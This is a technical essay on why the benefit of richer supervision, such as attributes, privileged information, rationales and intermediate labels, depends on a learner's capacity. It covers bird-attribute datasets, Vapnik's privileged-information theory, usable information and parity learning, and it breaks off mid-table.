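# Why the value of richer supervision depends on the capacity of the learner

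## What richer supervision is and what capacity means

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the animal in it. The program (the learner, or the model) adjusts its internal numbers a little at a time until its answers on these training examples come close to the labels. It is then judged on examples outside the training set, because a model that has merely memorised its training examples can do perfectly on them and badly on new ones. The share of new examples it gets wrong is its test error, and the share it gets right is its test accuracy.

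Richer supervision means any training signal beyond one label or one final score per example. A birdwatcher showing a beginner a crow would point out the beak and wings as well as naming the bird, and engineers can give a model similar detail. Richer supervision often helps, but the same addition can help one learner, do nothing for another and harm a third. Much of the difference seems to depend on the learner's capacity, a term researchers use for at least four different things.

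### One photograph, one name, 312 attributes

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Naming one species out of 200 conveys at most 7.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. Each photograph is also labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, mostly about the colour, pattern or shape of some part of the bird. These attributes could convey up to 312 bits per photograph, about forty times as much as the species name.

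The true figure is far lower. The attributes fall into 28 groups, and 15 of the attributes describe belly colour alone. If every bird had exactly one belly colour, those 15 answers together would carry less than four bits. The answers are also noisy because, according to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a single crowd worker with no special knowledge of birds annotated each image, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. The paper dealt with the noise by taking a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings.

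After the vote, all photographs of a species share the same attributes, so for a learner that already has the species name, the attributes add nothing about the particular photograph. They add only a table of which species have which features in common. With the 112 attributes that remain after processing, the table for 200 species holds at most 22,400 bits for the whole collection, compared with up to 90,000 bits in the species labels. The table may well be useful, but it provides much less information than 312 bits per picture would.

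The original, per-photograph attributes do describe the individual picture. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these attributes agree with the voted ones on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. When the researchers trained classifiers on the per-photograph attributes without the pictures, the best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. So counting bits gives only an upper limit on the useful information in the attributes, because some bits are wrong, some repeat each other, and some have little to do with the question.

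### The forms it takes and the ways it enters training

Attributes are one form among several. The table gives the main ones, with the way each most often enters training.

| Form | Example | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | This bird has a hooked beak | Extra target |
| Extra tasks | Also predict where the beak is | Extra target |
| Teacher probabilities | A larger model's estimate: 70% crow, 25% raven, 5% other | Extra target |
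| Rationales | A worked solution, written out before the answer | Extra target |
| Step rewards | A score for each line of a solution | Denser reward |
| Written feedback | The error message from a program that crashed | Input present only in training |

An extra target is something besides the main label that the learner must predict. A network that has to predict beak shape as well as species may develop internal features that help with both. It may also get worse at predicting species, which researchers call negative transfer.

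Richer supervision can also be an extra input that the learner has only in training, called privileged information. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) replaces the usual pair of input and label, (x, y), with a triplet (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the privileged information. In one example, x is the image of a biopsy, y indicates whether it shows cancer, and x\* is the pathologist's written report. The finished rule has to work from the image alone, because surgeons need an answer before a pathologist could write a report.

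The same information can often be given to a learner either as an input or as an extra output to predict. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995), in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, wanted to predict the risk of patients with pneumonia. Their training records contained laboratory results that a doctor would not yet have when making a decision, and they trained the network to predict these results as additional tasks. Caruana and de Sa, in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, showed that some features help more as extra outputs than as inputs.

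Denser rewards are used in reinforcement learning. The model (called the policy) produces an attempt, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Most recent work applies this to language models, which go through other training first. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, so the text supplies the labels. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, and reinforcement learning often comes last.

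A model solving a long mathematics problem may get only a single score, for its final answer. Under this outcome supervision, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines it, the learner sees every step but isn't told whether any of them was correct. Process supervision adds that information. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the two to a chess player who hears only who won and one who gets a grade for every move. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) roughly estimates the difference. Pretraining reveals up to 16 bits per token at the start and perhaps 3 later on, while a pass-or-fail reward reveals at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can run past 10,000 tokens. The essay describes these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn.

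Written feedback can combine two of these routes, as an input present only in training that produces a signal on every token. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a language model attempts a programming problem and receives feedback such as an error message. The same model, now with the message in its prompt, acts as a "self-teacher" and re-rates every token of the failed attempt. Training then pushes the model's ratings without the message towards the self-teacher's.

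### Four senses of capacity

In its oldest sense, capacity refers to the class of functions a learner can represent, meaning all the rules from input to answer that some setting of its parameters could produce. A learner that looks only at the average colour of a photograph cannot represent "has a hooked beak", no matter how many beaks its trainers label. Theorists measure the size of such a class in several ways, including the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. What a class can express is only an upper limit, and the survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes it from effective complexity, the complexity of the function that a trained model has learned.

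Engineers more often mean the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the whole voted table of bird attributes would fit into about 6,200 parameters, and modern networks have far more. The rate comes from language models and may not carry over exactly to image networks, but the margin is so wide that a small network which gains nothing from bird attributes probably still has room to store them. Recognising the attributes in pixels is harder than storing them. The number of parameters also doesn't determine capacity by itself. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the relation between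 them seems to depend on the architecture, and gives the example of a network with one narrow layer that everything must pass through.

The available inputs set a different limit, which is what anyone could infer from the information at hand when the model is in use. If a branch hides the bird's legs, no network of any size can determine their colour from the photograph. The early baselines of Wah and colleagues give an idea of how much accuracy a model can lose when it has to infer information. Their program identified 17.3% of the birds correctly when they supplied the true positions of the birds' parts at test time, and 10.3% when it had to find the parts itself.

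In *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, Ding and Akoglu (2026) used both kinds of help on models that make predictions from tables of data. They added summary statistics, which a model could compute from the table using some of its layers, and a description of the program that had generated the table. A bigger model might make the statistics unnecessary, but size alone will not recover the description if the table doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

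The remaining sense of capacity is prior skill, meaning what a model can do before it receives the richer supervision. For language models this includes using text in the prompt, since a self-teacher that cannot understand an error message cannot teach anything from it. Larger models tend to be more skilled, but a model's skill does not always match its size. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small models often do worse after training on long rationales or on those of a large teacher, and that this usually affects models specialised in mathematics less than general ones.

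### Measuring the value

The value of richer supervision is the test performance of a learner trained with it minus the test performance of the same learner trained without it, on the same data and with the same computation:

value = performance with richer supervision − performance without it

The "same data" condition matters because a teacher's probabilities can carry information from examples the learner never sees. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a speech-recognition model trained on 3% of the available recordings reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher's probabilities, a gain of 12.5 points. But the teacher had trained on all the recordings, and its probabilities carried much of the information in the other 97%, so the gain reflects more than a better way of labelling the same examples.

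More computation can even turn the advantage of richer supervision into a disadvantage. In one test, on biology questions, Hübotter and colleagues gave the self-teacher correct solutions from the model's own successful attempts and compared the result with a standard method that uses only a score per attempt. After one hour of training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% with the self-teacher and 35.6% with the standard method. After five hours, the scores were 52.8% and 55.8%, so the extra signal had made learning faster without improving the end result.

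The value defined above is the part of the information's potential that a learner realises. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential of privileged information as the difference in expected error between an idealised predictor that never has it and one that has it both in training and in use. A real learner has to give the information up at the end of training, and may realise all of that potential or none.

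Suppose someone trains five networks of increasing size on the bird photographs, training each one twice, first with species names alone and then from scratch with the attributes as extra targets. The numbers are invented.

| Network | Accuracy, names only | Accuracy, names and attributes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| Small | 45% | 47% | +2 |
| Medium | 65% | 74% | +9 |
| Large | 85% | 86% | +1 |
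| Very large | 90% | 89% | −1 |

The tiny network has few internal features, and those it uses for belly colours can't be used to identify the species. The medium one has room for both, and the attributes direct it to parts of the bird that it would have missed. The very large one finds those parts from the species names alone, so the attributes add only the crowd workers' mistakes. A researcher who tested only the three smaller networks would report, from correct measurements, that richer supervision favours strong learners, while one who tested only the three larger would report the reverse from equally correct measurements.

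### Two opposed expectations

Richer supervision can help a limited learner a lot, but the results described here do not show that a stronger learner would have gained less. Weak learners are often expected to gain most, on the reasoning that a strong learner can work out the intermediate steps between input and answer from labels alone, while a weak one cannot. Some results fit this expectation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) observes that small networks reach higher accuracy with a teacher's probabilities than with plain labels, and sets out to explain why they then need fewer neurons. In *full-FORCE* (2017), networks given an extra "hint" signal to produce during training learned a task that networks trained without one had failed to learn. On a second task, a network trained without the hint got 53% right, barely above chance, on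 time intervals outside its training range, while an identical network trained with a hint could extend to them. The hint experiment did not vary the size of the network.

The opposite expectation is that weak learners gain least, because they cannot fit or interpret the extra signal. Small models' trouble with long rationales fits this view. So does the capacity gap, where a student model can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one. Hübotter and colleagues tested models from one family on programming problems with written feedback. Their method did worse than the single-score method at 1.5 billion parameters and better at 7 billion.

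Both could be right over different ranges, as in the invented table. Similarly, in research on human students, *Learning From Multiple Representations* predicts the largest gains for students with moderate prior knowledge, who still need the help and can already use it.

Deciding between the two expectations in a given case requires at least four training runs, so that a weaker and a stronger learner can each be trained with and without the richer signal. Ideally, the two learners would differ in only one sense of capacity. This is hard to arrange with language models, because a model with more parameters can usually also represent more functions and starts with more skill. If the gain from the richer signal grows with model size, any of these differences could be the cause.

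## Statistical theory of information seen only in training

Statisticians who study privileged information want to know how many fewer training examples a learner needs when each example comes with an explanation. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist set out the problem in 2009, using triplets (x, x\*, y) as training examples. In one of Vapnik and Izmailov's examples, x is what doctors know about a patient before an operation, x\* is the record of complications during surgery and symptoms in the first week or two afterwards, and y is the outcome three weeks after the operation. The hospital has x\* for all its past patients but not for future ones.

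In this theory, capacity means the VC dimension of a class of functions. Straight lines in a plane, for instance, can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight possible ways but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A rule from a class with a small VC dimension is unlikely to fit a large set of examples by luck, so a good fit is evidence that the rule will work on new examples.

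### Slack and the two speeds of learning

Vapnik's argument starts from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two groups and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and the boundary as a list of weights w with an offset b. The SVM wants y(w·x + b) to be at least 1 for every example. Often no boundary achieves this, so the SVM allows each example i a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short:

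yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0

Training then keeps both the weights and the total slack small. A patient who recovered (y = +1) and whose score w·x + b is 0.4 has a slack of 0.6. If the score is −0.5, the slack is 1.5. Any slack above 1 means the patient is on the wrong side of the boundary.

How fast the learner improves with more examples depends on whether it needs slack. Let d be the VC dimension of its class and n the number of examples. If some rule in the class fits the training data without error, that rule's error on new examples is at most of order d/n, leaving out logarithmic factors. If no rule does, the error on new examples may exceed the training error by an amount of order √(d/n). Vapnik and Izmailov give an example in which the same guarantee requires 320 examples at the d/n rate and 100,000 at the √(d/n) rate.

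Their explanation, which they call a guess, is based on counting unknowns. When the data are separable, an SVM with N weights estimates N numbers from n examples. When they are not, each example also has an unknown slack, so the SVM must estimate N + n numbers from n examples, and the unknowns outnumber the examples however many there are. To check the guess, they imagined an oracle that gives the learner the slack of every training example under the best rule in the class. Only the N weights are then unknown, and the fast rate returns even though the data are not separable. *COS 511* (Garg, 2013), a set of notes on a lecture by Vapnik, gives the rule of thumb that the fast method needs about √m examples where the standard one needs m.

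Counting parameters is only a heuristic, and the oracle's benefit can be shown more directly. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) describes a general version in which the learner is told how much the best rule loses on each training example and keeps only rules that lose no more on any of them. A rule that errs one percentage point more often than the best one must, on at least 1% of examples, be wrong where the best rule is right. A single such example eliminates it, and the learner can expect to meet one within about 100 examples. Without the oracle, the learner has to compare two error rates, say 25% and 26%. Chance fluctuations in an error rate shrink only as 1/√n, so telling the two rules apart takes something like 10,000 examples.

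### What a real teacher can supply

No real teacher knows the slacks. A teacher may know things that predict them, though, and the algorithm SVM+, which Vapnik introduced in 2006, relies on this. In its simplest form it replaces the n separate slacks with one function of the privileged information, called the correcting function:

ξᵢ = w\*·x\*ᵢ + b\*

SVM+ fits w and w\* together. Suppose some patients looked healthy before surgery but did badly because they caught an infection in hospital. An ordinary SVM may bend its boundary to fit them, while SVM+ can learn that infection goes with large slack and leave the boundary alone. All patients share the same w\*, so the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of examples. The correcting function is not used after training.

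A setting called γ controls how complicated the correcting function may become. Gavrilov (2012) points out in *SVM+* that as γ approaches zero, the solutions of SVM+ come to include that of the ordinary SVM, so the method can ignore privileged information that doesn't fit. However, SVM+ has four settings to tune instead of two.

Whether SVM+ regains the fast rate depends on the correcting function, which comes from a class of VC dimension d\*. The error bound is the probability that the learned correcting function gives an example a slack above 1, plus a term of order (d + d\*)/n. The second term shrinks at the fast rate, but in standard situations the first converges to its best value at the slow rate, √(d\*/n). If d\* is much smaller than d, this improves on √(d/n), but the rate is still slow. A faster rate requires privileged information for which the correcting function converges faster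 than usual. Vapnik and Izmailov leave the choice of such information to the skill of the teacher.

They do argue that d\* might be small. Pixels can depict anything, so a rule that finds cancer in pixels must come from a rich class. A pathologist's report uses a specialised vocabulary for one disease, so a small class of rules over that vocabulary may be enough. They propose the ratio of the student's capacity to the teacher's as a measure of how much knowledge the teacher can pass on. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) restates the requirements for the fast rate as two conditions. The teacher's class must have a smaller capacity than the student's, and the teacher's explanations must produce convergence faster than 1/√n.

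Vapnik and Izmailov's other method, knowledge transfer, also depends on capacity. The learner first finds a good rule in terms of x\*, breaks it into fragments, and then learns to predict each fragment from x. This helps if each fragment is simpler than the whole rule. A linear rule has only one fragment, which is generally as hard to predict from x as the original label, so Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement. In their test on aerial video, a wide-view camera supplied 15 features for x and a high-resolution camera supplied 116 for x\*. With 192 training examples, transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error between a classifier using x and one using x\*. The number of features alone doesn't determine the VC dimension of these classifiers.

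### Privileged ERM

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the rule in a class with the lowest training loss. Pechyony and Vapnik's version, Privileged ERM, jointly chooses a decision function h, which takes x as input, and a correcting function φ, which takes x\*. It favours a φ with a small loss and penalises any example on which h has a larger loss than φ. Under their assumptions, the error of h approaches that of the best rule in its class at a rate of 1/n.

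The most demanding assumption is that some φ exactly reproduces the losses of the best h on every example that can occur. If none does, the bound on the learner's error still converges at the fast rate, but to the error of the best available φ, which may be higher than that of the best h. So a learner whose teacher gives poor explanations could converge quickly to a rule that is worse than the best h.

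Pechyony and Vapnik also constructed a small problem in which privileged information provably helps. It has four points on a line, and the best rule has error 1/4 − 2ε while a second rule has error 1/4 + ε. For ε = 0.001 these are 24.8% and 25.1%, and ordinary ERM learns at the slow rate until it has roughly 55,000 examples. The teacher places the four points differently in the privileged space, so that every correcting function compatible with the second rule has an error of at least 1/2. The two rules are then no longer nearly tied, and the guarantee improves at the fast rate from about 12 examples on. Both classes have VC dimension 2, so the gain comes from how well the teacher separates two similar rules, not from a smaller class.

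The method is easiest to follow when every loss is zero or one. The correcting function then marks the examples to ignore with φ(x\*) = 1. This suits crowd-sourced labels, for instance, if x\* indicates which workers were careless. Privileged ERM minimises the number of training examples that it either ignores or gets wrong, so ignoring an example counts the same as getting it wrong.

### An error in the capacity count

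To derive their guarantee, Pechyony and Vapnik needed the VC dimension of the combined problem, in which the learner chooses h and φ together. They claimed that it equals d + d\*. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives a counterexample with three training examples, all with the true label 0.

Three digits give a function's outputs on the three examples in order, so 001 outputs 1 only on the last example. The decision class contains 000, 001, 100 and 110. The correcting class contains 000, 001, 010 and 101. Neither class can produce all four combinations of outputs on any two of the examples, so each has VC dimension 1. The combined loss on an example is 1 if h is wrong or φ ignores the example, and the pairs below produce every possible pattern of losses on the three examples.

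| Pattern of losses | Decision function h | Correcting function φ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 000 |
| 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 011 | 001 | 010 |
| 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 101 | 000 | 101 |
| 110 | 110 | 000 |
| 111 | 110 | 001 |

The combined dimension is therefore 3, but the claimed formula gives 2. Sharoni and Sabato placed d copies of this construction side by side to obtain two classes of dimension d with a combined dimension of 3d. They traced the error to two swapped quantifiers in the original proof.

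They also proved a correct upper bound of about 13.77(d + d\* + 1) on the combined dimension. Their error bound uses a closely related class, which counts an example only if h misclassifies it and φ does not ignore it. For that class, they also proved a lower bound of d + d\* − 2. The combined capacity in the zero-one case therefore still grows in proportion to d + d\*, and the mistake affects constants more than rates.

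### When the privileged guarantee is better

With the capacity settled, Sharoni and Sabato compared the best guarantees they could give with and without privileged information. They first defined a fast term for a class of dimension d, where 1 − δ is the confidence that the guarantee holds:

R(d) = [8d ln(n + 1) + 4 ln(4/δ)] / n

For ordinary ERM with training error e, the guarantee is

true error ≤ e + √(e·R(d)) + R(d)

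The middle term is the slow one. It disappears when e = 0, which is the separable case again. For Privileged ERM, let g be the share of training examples that φ ignores, u the share that it keeps and h still gets wrong, and D the combined dimension. The guarantee becomes

true error ≤ g + u + √(g·R(d\*)) + √(u·R(D)) + R(d\*) + R(D)

Ignoring examples cannot lower the starting point, because g + u is never less than e. If it were, the same h without φ would make fewer training errors than the minimum. Any advantage must come from the remaining terms, and the hope is that φ accounts for most of the errors and has a small dimension d\*.

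This calculation uses n = 10,000 examples, d = 10 and a training error of 0.1. All the errors are on ignored examples, so g = 0.1 and u = 0. The calculation omits the confidence term with δ, and D stands for d + d\*.

| Part of the guarantee | Ordinary ERM | Privileged, d\* = 2 | Privileged, d\* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors or ignored examples | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Slow term | 0.086 | 0.038 | 0.172 |
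| Fast term for d or d\* | 0.074 | 0.015 | 0.295 |
| Fast term for D | – | 0.088 | 0.368 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

A simple correcting function improves the guarantee by about two percentage points, but a complicated one makes it nearly useless. The advantage is gone at d\* = 3, where the total is about 0.265. With a million examples, the same formulas give an advantage up to d\* = 7, though both guarantees are then within about a percentage point of 0.11. Setting D to d + d\* also favours the privileged learner. If D were as large as the proven upper limit allows, about 179 for d\* = 2, the fast term in the privileged learner's guarantee would exceed 1 on its own, making the guarantee meaningless.

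Sharoni and Sabato's general result is that the privileged guarantee can match or beat the ordinary one only if

d\* ≤ 2.25·d + o(1)

where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as the dimensions or the number of examples grow. The formulas above in fact imply a stricter limit. Since √a + √b is at least √(a + b), and D is at least d\* whenever both dimensions exceed 1, the two slow terms of the privileged guarantee add up to at least √(e·R(d\*)). The privileged fast terms are always larger than R(d). So the privileged guarantee can only be smaller if d\* is below d, which is Vapnik and Izmailov's condition that the teacher's class be smaller than the student's.

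The student's capacity affects the gain in two opposite ways. In the worked example, with d\* = 2 and a training error of 0.1, privileged information makes the guarantee worse by about 0.01 when d = 4, but improves it by about 0.02 when d = 10 and by about 0.10 when d = 40. A student with a larger class has more to gain because it has more rules to choose between. But a larger class usually also fits the training data better, which reduces the gain. With d = 40, the gain disappears once the training error falls below about 0.005.

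When the training error is zero, the guarantee for the privileged learner is always worse than the one for the ordinary learner. Sharoni and Sabato's sufficient condition for an advantage requires √u to be no larger than a multiple of √e minus a positive quantity, which is impossible when e = 0. The ordinary learner already has the fast rate, so φ has no slow term to reduce, but the privileged learner's bound still grows with the capacity of φ. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, and in those cases this theory doesn't guarantee any benefit from privileged information of this kind.

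### How far the limit reaches

A worse guarantee does not necessarily mean a worse learner, because both formulas are upper limits that must hold for every possible distribution of data, and a particular problem can be much easier than the worst one. Pechyony and Vapnik's four-point problem, where d\* equals d, is outside the range in which Sharoni and Sabato's comparison allows a gain. The analysis of the four-point problem still shows a gain because it also takes into account how much the nearly optimal rules differ from each other.

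Sharoni and Sabato proved that the slow rate for the correcting function is unavoidable in general. If n is below (d\* − 1)/(1280ε²), there is a distribution for which, with a small but fixed probability, the share of training examples that some φ ignores is more than ε below the share it ignores under the full distribution. When the privileged information is high-dimensional, such as a high-resolution scan that accompanies a low-resolution one, the learner can therefore badly underestimate how much it is ignoring.

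Their result concerns one algorithm with zero-one losses, and it assumes that the learner can find the exact minimum. In practice that minimum is often too hard to compute, so learners minimise a smoother substitute. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information might have a computational benefit here, for example by identifying outliers that make the substitute a worse match for the true goal. That benefit would not depend on d\* being small.

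Attempts to extend the fast rate beyond SVMs have also needed strong assumptions. Provodin and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that there is little theoretical justification for when privileged information should help. Their experimental re-tests also found no reliable gain. One proof of a 1/n rate for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, requires the variance of the model to be arbitrarily small, an assumption the paper leaves unchecked. Another analysis showed that a teacher with privileged information reduces the variance of a linear student, but the setting included extra unlabelled examples. Provodin and colleagues calculated that without those examples the variance slightly increases.

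### Newer theory

Bokov and colleagues avoid the limit on d\* by measuring complexity differently. Their framework, PAC-Bayes, treats the result of learning as a probability distribution over rules, which starts from a prior distribution chosen before the data arrive. The learner pays for how far training has moved the distribution from the prior, and not for the size of the whole class. The guarantee for an idealised learner that always has x\* is better than for one that never has it exactly when

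fall in training error > extra movement from the prior / λ

where λ sets how strongly the training data count. A very rich class of privileged rules is acceptable under this criterion if a small movement within it lowers the training error a lot. High-resolution scans are therefore not excluded in advance.

The researchers account separately for x\* being unavailable after training. They prove that a gain in the guarantee survives if it exceeds λ times the increase in training error caused by removing x\*. As in Sharoni and Sabato's work, they are comparing upper limits on the error. To prove that the true error is lower with x\*, they need the stricter condition that the fall in training error exceeds the sum of the two learners' movements and some further terms.

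They tested their measure on two small problems. In the first, the learner estimated a mixture of two bell curves from eight points, and the privileged information was which curve each point came from. Across different amounts of overlap between the curves, the measure had a correlation of 0.911 with the actual gain on new data. In the second, a classifier learned a circular boundary from 50 training points. Labels near the boundary were unreliable, and x\* showed roughly how close each point was to it. As the researchers added noise to x\*, both the measure and the gain in accuracy shrank. These results are encouraging, but the tests used losses that the theorems don't cover, and both were set up so that removing x\* caused no distortion. The measure may also be too hard to compute for a large model.

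Ding and Akoglu study the error that would remain even with unlimited data, which the VC comparisons leave out. Privileged ERM picks h from the same class with or without x\*, so privileged information cannot improve the best rule available. Ding and Akoglu's model for tabular data adds a component that learns to reconstruct the privileged description from the table, and training gradually replaces the true description with the reconstruction. Under idealised assumptions, they derive conditions under which privileged information reduces this remaining error.

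A proof of concept on artificial data compared three grades of privileged information: summary statistics of the table, the parameters of the bell curves that generated it, and the parameters behind each individual point. Final training loss fell with each more detailed grade. The model received the two more detailed grades during use as well as training, so those results show how much the information could help, not how much of that benefit a deployed model would keep without it. A version that had to reconstruct the middle grade performed about as well as one that received it.

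## Theory of intermediate steps and of usable information

The guarantees for Privileged ERM concern the number of training examples and assume that the learner can find the best rule in its class. A learner with limited computing power may never find that rule, however many examples it has. A hint can then determine whether the learner succeeds, even if an ideal learner could have worked out everything in the hint from the inputs.

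Encryption is the clearest example. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that intercepted encrypted messages contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are almost useless to everyone else. The decrypted text adds no information in principle, but it is the only version most readers can use.

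### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information measures how much an ideal predictor's uncertainty about Y falls when it learns X. Xu and colleagues replace the ideal predictor with a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules open to a particular learner. Each rule f turns an input x into probabilities for the possible answers, written f[x](y). The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the rules in the family can reach:

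H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the rules have no access to X. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The tosses determine y, so their mutual information with y is one bit. A logistic classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, can't use any of it. Neither toss alone helps predict y, and the classifier can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the V-information is zero. Adding a third input, x₃ = x₁·x₂, which is 1 only if both tosses are 1, raises the V-information to one bit, because y equals the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃.

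Shannon's theory rules out such a jump, because its data processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase the mutual information with Y. This makes sense for an ideal predictor, which could do any computation itself. But the logistic classifier cannot multiply two inputs, so it benefits from being given their product. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information.

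The value of x₃ therefore depends on the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this quantity usable conditional information, meaning what a variable adds, for a given family, beyond another variable already available to the family. The table gives it for three families, with losses in bits.

| Family | Loss without x₃ | Loss with x₃ | Value of x₃ |
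|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that read one input | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Weighted sums of all inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All functions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest family gains a little, because y is never 1 when x₃ is 1. The middle family gains most, and the strongest gains nothing because it could already compare the two tosses. The gain rises and then falls as the family of functions grows, much as it did for the invented bird networks.

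V-information treats the hint as an input that is still available when the model is used. Xu and colleagues require every family to include rules that ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. An extra target lacks this safeguard because training penalises a network for ignoring it. V-information also describes the best rule in the family, which training may not find.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a learner with limited computation can learn from a data set. They divide the data's information into structure that the learner can extract, which they call epiplexity, and the rest, which looks random to that learner. Epiplexity is defined as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation. A rough estimate is the area between a network's falling loss curve and its final loss.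 A file of randomly generated access keys has many bits but almost no epiplexity, because the loss on it hardly falls. A learner with more computing power can find structure in data that looks random to a weaker one, so a long rationale might have high epiplexity for one model and be mostly noise for another. Epiplexity does not depend on the task, though, so a signal with plenty of it may still be irrelevant to the main label.

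### Ten bits out of thirty

The gap between what the data determine and what a learner can find is much larger in the following problem. Each input is a string of 30 random bits, and the label is the parity of ten of them, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. The learner must find which ten positions count, out of 30,045,015 possible sets.

A few dozen examples are enough to identify the right set. A wrong set gives the right label on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 32 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is below 1%. The learner can find the right set without checking all 30 million one at a time, because parity is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so each example is a linear equation with 30 unknowns, one for each position. With about 40 examples, Gaussian elimination almost always solves these equations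 in a few tens of thousands of simple operations. The method needs correct labels, because it adds equations together and a single wrong label can spoil the answer.

Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes, each in the direction that most reduces the average loss. This works well when a partly correct rule does better than a wrong one, but with parity it does no better. A network that has found nine of the ten positions is still right only half the time, because the tenth bit flips the answer on half of the inputs.

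The signal is weak because, over random inputs, the parities of any two different sets are uncorrelated. Suppose a small change to one weight would raise the network's output on some inputs and lower it on others. The squared correlations of this pattern of rises and falls with all 30 million parities add up to at most 1, so its correlation with the true parity is typically no more than about 1/5,500. Distinguishing that from chance takes roughly 30 million examples.

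The learner can also train on the running parities, which are the first of the ten bits, then the parity of the first two, and so on up to the label. Each running parity equals the one before, flipped if one new bit is 1. Given the previous value, there are at most 30 candidates for the new bit, or at most 300 over the ten steps. After 15 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits the data is below 1%. The intermediate targets roughly halve the number of examples needed and cut the number of candidates by a factor of 100,000. They also make learning by gradient descent easier, because only two inputs matter at each step.

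Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a result of this kind in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, for a version in which half of the bits are relevant. Their intermediate labels are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on. These labels reduce the number of training updates that a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input a symbol at a time) needs from exponential to polynomial in the number of bits.

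During training, the network receives the correct earlier results as input, but in use it must rely on the results it computed itself. Mistakes can therefore build up, though only in proportion to the number of steps. If each of ten steps is wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 10% of the time.

The negative half of the result applies only to full gradient descent, not to the more common stochastic kind, which uses a few examples at a time. Other researchers have shown that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights. From ordinary starting weights, learning them still seems hard. Wies and colleagues trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known older language model, on 32-bit inputs, and it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. With the intermediate labels, it learned the same task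 easily.

They also extended the positive result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, given labels for enough of the intermediate steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from final answers alone. It is still unknown whether a handful of step labels would be enough for parity.

A network trained this way also writes out its intermediate results when it answers a question, so it gets more computation per answer as well as more supervision. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

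### Three shapes in a picture

An older experiment used the same network with and without the intermediate target. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, generated black-and-white images, each containing three Pentomino shapes (figures made of five squares) in different sizes and rotations. The task was to decide whether all three were the same shape. The first part of the network examined each of 64 blocks of the image separately, and the second part combined the results into a yes or no.

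In one version, the researchers trained the first part to name the shape in each block or report that the block was empty, then trained the second part on the final question. In the other, they trained both parts together on the final question alone. Guessing gives an error of about 50%.

| Training images | Test error without hints | Test error with hints | Value of hints (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
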